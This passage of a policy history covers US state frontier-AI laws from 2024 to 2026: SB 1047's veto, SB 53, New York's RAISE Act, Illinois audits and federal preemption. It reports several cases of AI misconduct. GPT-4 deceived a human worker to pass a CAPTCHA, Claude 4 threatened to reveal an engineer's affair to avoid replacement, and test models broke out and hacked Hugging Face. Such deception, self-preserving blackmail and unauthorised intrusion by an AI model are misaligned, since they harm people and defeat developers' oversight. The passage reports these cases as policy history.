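The attorney general could have sought civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the first penalty could not have exceeded about $10 million. Damages could have cost much more. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have compared the quality of its safety protocol with those of its rivals, so a company with a worse plan would have run a greater legal risk. This was Anthropic's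 idea of deterrence, though the bill's annual audits and injunctions went beyond what Anthropic had asked for.

### Supporters and opponents

The scientists divided over the bill much as they had over the extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton called it a sensible approach and wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Yoshua Bengio thought it a practical way to test powerful systems. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, opposed it. LeCun said it would kill open-source AI, while Ng preferred rules on specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also published open letters against the bill.

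Elon Musk's support made the bill harder to portray as a project of Democrats hostile to technology. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it, as did more than 120 people from Hollywood. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also wrote in support, since AI threatened to copy its members' voices and take their work. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, observed that some of the actors dismissed the risk of catastrophe and backed the bill anyway. By September, fear of extinction was only one of the coalition's motives.

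The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and most of the industry's trade associations. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on 21 August that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks were a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. Its letter listed what Washington had already done, including Biden's order, the White House commitments and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company did not criticise a single provision. OpenAI did share the worry that companies might leave the state, but he was right that its letter offered hardly any analysis of the bill's text.

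OpenAI's case against the bill is strong evidence that voluntary measures can hold back a law. Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency the year before, but his company now cited voluntary promises and an executive order, which Trump would soon revoke, as reasons for California to hold off. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also argued in a letter of 22 August that the bill would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). But the promises also helped the bill's supporters. State Senate staff had pointed out in April that the companies had already pledged to do much of what the bill would require, so they could hardly call it impossible.

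Federal Democrats did the most political damage to the bill. On 7 August, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener a letter calling it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024). She argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties and that developers who feared liability would stop publishing their models. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California then urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him.

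### Anthropic changes its position

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain and still disliked some provisions. He set out the arguments on both sides to help the governor decide and did not ask him to sign, so the letter was weaker than an endorsement, although Astral Codex Ten counts it as support.

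He also thought the bill had drawn so much opposition because its proponents had, until very late, underrated how much burdensome or badly aimed rules could harm the cause of preventing catastrophes. Anthropic had made a similar point in July, when it blamed much of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety, such as the price lists. Anthropic had an interest in lighter rules, but it agreed with the sponsors about the danger, so it had no reason to invent a fault in their tactics to dismiss their fears.

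### The votes

The state Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 to 1. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the final version the next day by 30 to 9. Early reports differ slightly because legislators can add or change votes after a count. For example, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15.

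Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill became weaker on most points that industry cared about. The concessions won cautious approval from Anthropic but not from OpenAI, Google or Meta, and members of Congress still objected. The legislature could have overridden a veto with two-thirds of each house, but supporters would have needed 54 of the Assembly's 80 votes, six more than they had.

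### What the polls asked

Each side commissioned polls, and the results differ so much that they say as much about the questions as about the bill.

| Who paid | Who answered | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Californians | 28%, with 46% opposed |
| Both sides, with agreed wording | Californians | 62%, with 25% opposed |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation | Californians | About 59% in July, 65% in early August, 70% in late August |
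| Center for AI Safety | Californians | 77% |
| Economic Security Project | Registered voters across the United States | 78% |

The Chamber's question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI. Respondents heard that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars" in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The final bill created no such agency and applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, or $10 million to retrain one.

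The supporters' questions were slanted the other way. The Center for AI Safety and the Economic Security Project used nearly identical descriptions of the bill, saying companies would have to test for risks such as biological weapons or a shutdown of the power grid and add "reasonable safeguards". Few people will say they oppose safeguards against biological weapons, and neither organization mentioned a cost.

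The jointly worded poll is the fairest guide, and in it supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Support was 8 points lower than in the institute's last poll and 34 points higher than in the Chamber's, so the Chamber's question distorted opinion more. None of these polls shows that voters would have rewarded Newsom for signing the bill, because people can approve of a proposal without it affecting their vote. But the polls suggest that descriptions of catastrophe did not put the public off.

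### Newsom's message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. He began his message to the state Senate by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, then gave two main objections (Newsom, 2024).

His first objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. Covering only the largest models, he wrote, could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. His second was that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and set strict standards for even basic functions if a large model performed them.

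The first of these objections implies that the bill covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. They match the industry coalition's April complaint almost exactly. Astral Codex Ten dismissed the first as an opinion that nobody held, but the coalition had put it in writing. The objection had some substance, because SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order had set for biological models. However, legislators could have added one in a sentence, and Newsom did not ask for it.

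The second objection, that the bill should regulate how AI is used, fits the bill's purpose badly. Rules based on use work for hiring software because the employer is known and must obey the law. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen would ignore such rules, so the developer is the only party on whom the state can usefully place a duty. The EU had already rejected much the same argument from France, Germany and Italy.

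Newsom nevertheless accepted much of what the campaigners had been saying. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols with clear and enforceable consequences. He disagreed with those who saw no problem, or no role for California in matters of national security, directly rejecting OpenAI's main argument. But he wanted evidence first, and refused to accept a law that did not rest on an empirical study of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He announced that academic experts, including Li, would help the state develop guardrails.

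Newsom's veto message shares wording with Lofgren's letter. She had written that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the message uses the same words in a passage praising the US AI Safety Institute. She also described AI safety science as "still in its infancy", and Newsom wrote the same of the technology. His staff may have copied from her letter, or both may have drawn on the same lobbying points. Either way, his reasoning seems to draw more on Lofgren and the trade associations than on OpenAI.

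### Did talk of extinction cause the veto?

The case that it did rests mainly on Lofgren's letter. If Newsom's staff were working from it, they would have seen her complaint about hypothetical existential risks. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, had made the same complaint in the spring, saying the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Newsom never mentioned extinction, but he contrasted the bill with "actual threats" and "specific, known risks", which makes sense only if the dangers the bill addressed seem speculative.

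However, the Senate had voted 32 to 1 for the bill seven weeks after its staff circulated the extinction statement. By August the sponsors had largely stopped mentioning extinction in their official announcements. Wiener's office described the bill as protection from cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime, and the legislature's findings used similar terms. Opposition nevertheless grew over those months. Altman had signed the extinction statement, so disbelief in the danger is very unlikely to explain OpenAI's opposition. Newsom endorsed the need for precautions, although dismissing the danger as science fiction would have pleased many of the bill's opponents.

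The timing does not fit well with the narrower claim that apocalyptic talk lost the bill the support of academics and open-source developers who might have accepted it on other grounds. LeCun had declined to sign the extinction statement in 2023, before the bill existed, while prominent academics such as Bengio and Stuart Russell supported both the statement and the bill. Open-source developers also had a concrete objection. The March version of the bill required a developer to be able to switch off every copy of a model on any computer, which is impossible once anyone can download it. A reasonable developer would have opposed that clause regardless of what the bill's sponsors believed about extinction.

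The June text limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled, and the Assembly's staff wrote that open-source users could "rest easy". But on 7 August Lofgren still warned that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models. Li made the same argument in *Fortune*, and Pelosi cited Li's article in opposing the bill. Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage pointing out that Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz and that neither *Fortune* nor Pelosi had said so. The sponsors' reputation may have made critics quicker to assume the worst about the text, though almost any group that asked for a kill switch would have drawn the same suspicion.

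Open-source developers still had one reason to worry, because a developer had to test for what other people might do to its model after release and could face liability if a modified copy materially helped to cause a disaster. Unlike a company that keeps its model on its own servers, a company that publishes the weights cannot withdraw the model. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who co-founded Creative Commons, argued that the bill would help open-source AI because developers would trust models that someone had tested. That is plausible, but it would have done little to reassure a company deciding whether to publish its next model.

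### The case for lobbying

Supporters of the bill attribute the veto to money and influence. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, puts the investor Ron Conway first. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against the bill. The blog also names the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, and suggests that Pelosi wanted to deny a victory to Wiener, a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. It calls the reasons in the veto message "bullsh*t".

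The connections make this plausible, and the opponents were better placed than the campaigners to reach a governor. But the blog's sources had just lost the fight over the bill, and nothing they say shows that Conway or anyone else changed Newsom's mind. Newsom also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he was not simply refusing whatever the industry disliked. His critics saw those bills as cover for the veto, but the bills may have been, as he said, laws against harms that had already happened.

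Newsom's critics also point to his ambitions, since many people expected him to run for president. That explanation is hard to test. Polls suggested that signing the bill would please voters, so ambition explains the veto only if he cared more about donors, party leaders and the state's reputation for technology. In that case, it is the same as the lobbying explanation.

Start-ups' fears probably had some influence of their own. Once the bill had a $100 million floor, few if any start-ups would have had duties under it. But many of them build on models that larger companies publish for free, and they would have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing. In its statement thanking Newsom, CalChamber (2024) called AI safety rules "critical" but said this bill would have put California's place as a global hub of innovation at risk. Newsom had also opened his veto message with the state's position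 in the AI industry.

Newsom most likely vetoed the bill because organised opposition from industry and congressional Democrats made a veto the easier course, and doubts about evidence gave him a respectable reason for it. Speculative dangers made those doubts easier to voice. But a bill that covered only biological weapons and cyberattacks would have met nearly the same resistance, because its opponents were mostly fighting over liability, open models and who should regulate. Without the alarm of 2023, the bill would probably not have existed.

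### Measured against the yardstick

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have been binding law with a stronger sanction than anything in Biden's order. It would have covered very few companies. In June, Assembly staff estimated that the bill would cover a model only if it used roughly ten times the computing power of any that then existed. Those few companies would have had heavy duties, the heaviest being a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. The attorney general could have enforced these duties, but with fairly small penalties before damages. The bill scores nothing on the last of the five questions because it never came into force.

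Compared with the March draft, the final bill had a weaker regulator and narrower penalties and covered fewer companies, but its rules on audits and publication were firmer. Wiener gave up more than he gained, and because the governor vetoed the bill, his concessions did not produce a law that year.

Campaigners disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted to join unions and critics of present-day AI harms in demanding a much broader law. Left-wing magazines such as *Jacobin* had covered the fight sympathetically, and the editor of *Current Affairs* had written that he no longer thought most claims about AI's power were hype. Ball urged campaigners not to form such an alliance. He described the safety movement as a long-term friend of technological progress and proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency rules for the leading developers.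 The law that Newsom signed a year later, after his experts had reported, was much closer to Ball's proposal.

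## State frontier laws after the veto: California, New York and Illinois

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a much smaller bill that required the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, to expand its work on how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through mass-casualty events. In the same announcement, his office named the experts who would advise him on guardrails (California Governor's Office, 2024). Both moves shaped the law he signed a year later. The disaster agency now receives reports of AI safety incidents, and legislators built the law around the experts' advice.

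### The experts' report

Three people led the working group: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047 in print; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. That September, legislative staff quoted the report at length in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed.

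The experts wanted policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Their main recommendation was transparency. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and AI developers likewise know more about their models' risks than outsiders do. The experts favoured compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also noticed a gap in whistleblower law, because an employee who reveals that a company broke its own safety policy may not be revealing anything illegal.

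They were more cautious about which developers to cover. They thought no single threshold would be enough, and that lawmakers needed a way to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. They also warned against selecting developers by size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

Newsom had asked for evidence, and a panel co-led by a critic of SB 1047 had given him a report that supported legal duties. The case for a law now depended less on people who had signed warnings. Assembly staff still quoted the extinction statement, but they also cited experiments. In one, GPT-4 told a human worker that it was visually impaired so that the worker would help it with a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. In another, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair after being told that he would soon replace it.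 Staff conceded that these were laboratory results and that experts disagreed about what they meant.

### SB 53 against SB 1047

Newsom signed Scott Wiener's second bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first. The new law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

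These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about it, and how they use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage models that they use only internally. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

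| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
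| Before training | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, adopt a safety protocol | No separate duty |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed; a report must accompany it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, even about models outside the bill | New protections for staff who work on the risk of critical incidents |
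| Penalties | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Cloud companies | Had to check large customers | No duty |
| Who updates the thresholds | A state agency and board | The legislature, on a state department's advice |

SB 53 keeps the parts of SB 1047 that required disclosure and drops the parts that limited what a company could train or release. It is stricter in one respect, because the attorney general does not have to wait for harm or an imminent threat to seek a penalty for a missing document, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework.

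The July 2025 version of SB 53 was tougher and required yearly audits from 2030. In their analysis that month, staff wrote that this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

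Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious approval, supported SB 53. It praised the new bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier one. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. They thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct a breach. They also objected to the revenue threshold, quoting the experts' warning about DeepSeek. They were right that legislators had ignored that advice, although companies that dislike regulation had an obvious interest in pointing out that the bill was too narrow.

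Newsom left room for federal rules to take over, promising "alignment" if Congress adopted national standards at least as protective as California's (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). The California Governor's Office (2025) said the state's technology department would recommend updates to the law every year.

### What Governor Hochul changed in New York

New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Democrats Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate sponsored it. Like SB 1047, the bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

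Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, waited almost until the end of the year, when the bill would have died without her signature. She first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from SB 53 but keep some of New York's additions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it the following month.

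| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed, from 1 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it covers | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if people are in imminent danger |
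| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | No dedicated office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers |

Lobbying is the obvious explanation for the cuts. Technology companies spent the second half of 2025 pressing Hochul to weaken or reject the bill. In November a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Bores. President Trump signed an order targeting state AI laws eight days before Hochul acted. But there was also a reasonable argument for her position, since companies were already preparing to follow SB 53 and a second set of definitions would have added work without much benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law.

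Local press called New York's final law "watered down", which is fair compared with the bill the legislature passed. The law still goes further than California's SB 53. Companies must report an incident within three days instead of fifteen, and must describe their safety measures "in detail", while SB 53 requires only a description of their "approach". New York's dedicated office may matter more than either difference, because California gave a similar job to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

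### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further. Its House of Representatives voted unanimously for the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modelled in large part on the California and New York laws. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the same fines as New York.

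The new requirement is a yearly audit. From 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor and give it whatever material it needs. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. It must also disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, and the company must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill.

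The auditor checks whether a company has done what it said it would do, so a company with a weak framework could pass. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards".

Lawmakers told Capitol News Illinois that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers sell the same models everywhere, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have created a national standard in practice. That seems right for the shared rules, and it is also true of the audits, since an auditor who examines a company's framework for Illinois is examining the one it uses in California.

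### The hack that fell outside SB 53

The first serious test came with the July breakouts, less than three weeks after Pritzker signed. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Meta and Anthropic each disclosed a similar breakout within days.

Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of this triggered SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that death, injury or a catastrophe has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody can easily fall outside all four. The public learned of the hack because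 OpenAI chose to reveal it.

Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. He has an interest in saying so, but the text of the two bills supports him. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, whether or not a product had been released or anyone had been hurt. SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack, but it would have given the state a rule to apply.

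OpenAI's reaction is better evidence, because the company had opposed SB 53. On 21 August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It wanted to define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely matches what its own models had just done, and would leave out other kinds of loss of control. Still, OpenAI was now asking for a stronger disclosure law, and the hack is the only plausible reason for the timing.

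### California's audit bills

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent testing. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organisations" competent to assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence.

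Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis, lists four AI bills, including SB 53, whose earlier versions would have required audits, and notes that California had still not enacted such a requirement. Trade associations had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no agreed standards. Committee staff took this seriously and saw the missing standards, more than any dislike of audits, as the main obstacle. On that view, SB 813 and AB 1405 prepare for a later mandate. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits.

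California has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for auditors, the same day that audits become compulsory in Illinois. Auditors there must follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Illinois auditors will probably borrow California's criteria if they are good, but if they are late, the first audits will depend on whatever the auditors and their clients think reasonable.

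Amendments also weakened SB 813 before it became law. The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough. The signed law gives that work to the existing agency.

### Was new alarm the reason?

State law has become stricter since SB 53, though in small steps. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports and set higher fines for repeat offences. Illinois added audits, and California began to license potential auditors. But no state has revived the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models that legislators in California and New York passed in 2024 and 2025, which Democratic governors blocked in both states.

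Alarm only partly explains these steps. The stricter parts of New York's law come from a bill introduced in March 2025, before SB 53 was final. Illinois passed its audit rule in the weeks after Anthropic's Claude Mythos frightened governments, which may have made a unanimous vote easier. But SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 had already included audits, and the Illinois law was signed before the July breakouts.

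The September bills offer the clearest link between public alarm and legislation. Sen. Jerry McNerney said in his office's signing announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that the public had learned "just this week" that powerful AI posed real threats to humanity. But the state Senate had approved the bill, SB 813, by 31 votes to 7 before the July hacks, and McNerney also credited the 2025 expert report. The new alarm gave Newsom a good reason to sign the bill and McNerney a good way to describe it, but the bill had been written before that alarm. Neither September bill extended SB 53 to models in testing, the change most clearly needed after the hack.

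### Company promises as legal duties

Much of what these laws require began as voluntary practice, in the safety frameworks that companies published before Bletchley and promised in Seoul. Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic also wrote in its letter of support that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

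This is good evidence that self-regulation can prepare the way for law. It didn't end resistance, since OpenAI already had a framework and opposed SB 53 anyway, but it supplied the content of the bill. Legislators even let developers meet the disclosure requirement by including the required information in the "system card" they normally publish with a model.

SB 53 risks letting companies set their own legal standard. It lists the subjects a framework must address, but not how safe a model has to be, so a company that promises more is more exposed to fines. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. If the accusation is right, the violation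 exists only because OpenAI made the commitment. Lawyers might therefore advise other companies to write vaguer frameworks.

SB 53 does not lock in any company's safety standards, because a company can lower them whenever it likes by publishing the new version and its reasons. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers under competitive pressure could quietly "dial back" their safety programmes. The law makes that harder to do quietly, because companies must keep a public framework, but it relies on their sense of embarrassment to maintain the framework's quality.

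At least one company's chief executive wants stricter laws than these. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The authorities could block the release of a model that failed. This would restore something like SB 1047's ban, but with a regulator, which SB 1047 lacked. Two years earlier Anthropic had objected to state officials dictating safety plans in advance. Amodei explained the change by saying that risks which used to be abstract were now "clearly here", so in his case, at least, new capabilities did move a company towards supporting stricter law.

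### Enforcement so far

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported, because SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. No fines are known to have been imposed under the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He told Cheng (*Rob Bonta*, 2026) that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney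 General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the two main accusations are deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, an old doctrine that states have used against polluters and opioid makers. California's biggest case against a frontier developer relies on general law because SB 53 had no rule against what happened. SB 53 might still help Attorney General Bonta, because it requires OpenAI to publish safety claims that he can compare with what the company did.

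### Measured against the yardstick

All three laws are binding statutes, which makes them stronger than anything in Britain or Biden's short-lived reporting duty. They cover very few companies and require little of them. Those companies must publish a framework, follow it, report the worst incidents and, in Illinois, pay an auditor. None of the laws lets a state order a developer to hold back a model.

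Enforcement is the weakest part of these laws. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and far less for OpenAI or Google. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. New York's specialised office and Illinois's auditors should make violations easier to find, but neither had started work by December 2026. Only SB 53 was in force by then, and it had been since January.

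These laws are a clear gain over 2024, when no American state regulated frontier developers as such. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in nearly every row of the table, but it became law. The federal government could still override the state laws. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration was already trying to override the states by the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

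## The campaign to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

Since the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. If warnings about frontier models provoked a backlash anywhere, it should be visible in that campaign. But few state AI laws concern frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, an association of technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. California's SB 53 appears to be the only one of those 131 that regulated frontier developers as a class. States wrote many more rules on subjects such as chatbots that talk to children and employers' use of AI.

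### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate can pass that kind of bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, so the ban's supporters did not need any Democratic votes. The supporters offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

They did need nearly every Republican senator, and by late June Republican governors and prominent state senators were speaking out against the ban. On Sunday 29 June, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate. It would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. Blackburn also hoped that Cruz would help her own bill on children's safety online, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

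The deal lasted about a day. That night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Campaign groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, reportedly called her office to change her mind, and Davis claims he urged Trump not to endorse the ban. By late Monday Blackburn had backed an amendment to remove the ban. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed the amendment too, and the Senate passed it on 1 July by 99 to 1.

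The margin makes the opposition look much larger than it had been. Cruz himself voted with the majority, and two days earlier the ban had seemed likely to survive in a shorter form. The compromise Blackburn had accepted is better evidence of what moved senators. It would have stopped states from enforcing anything like SB 1047 for five years, and she withdrew from it only when she learned that laws protecting children and artists were still at risk.

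Fear of frontier models therefore seems to account for more of the organising than of the votes. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign on AI safety, helped build the coalition, and the newsletter Transformer doubts that Blackburn would have changed her mind without them. But many of their allies cared about child safety and other present harms, Bannon's wing of the party distrusted large technology companies, and the governors presumably wanted to keep their own powers. Transformer called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and bet that a ban on only SB 1047-style state rules would have passed. That guess can't be tested directly, but it deserves some weight because Transformer is sympathetic to the safety groups and had reason to give them more of the credit.

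### The defence bill and the December order

In the week of the vote, Representative Brett Guthrie said he would look for another way to override the states. On 16 September a House member introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025*, a bill with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws (AIP, 2025). That month the policy analyst Adam Thierer told the House Judiciary Committee that AI systems become more useful as more people use them, so a "regulatory cacophony" of conflicting state rules would hold back investment and competition across the country.

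Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by 19 November. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats and some Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, saw it as a favour to technology companies that would leave people unprotected. Negotiators left it out of the final bill in December.

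Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to whatever remained in a federal broadband fund after it paid for new networks. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that Trump told the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws and threatened other grants. The White House promised to spare laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children, but made no such promise about frontier safety laws.

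A president cannot cancel a state law, because only federal law can override one. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this objection to each step the administration has taken, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump could instead tell his lawyers to sue, withhold money where Congress had given him the discretion, and ask Congress for a statute. Critics in both parties also thought stopping the states would be a gift to companies that faced almost no federal oversight.

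### What the order has achieved

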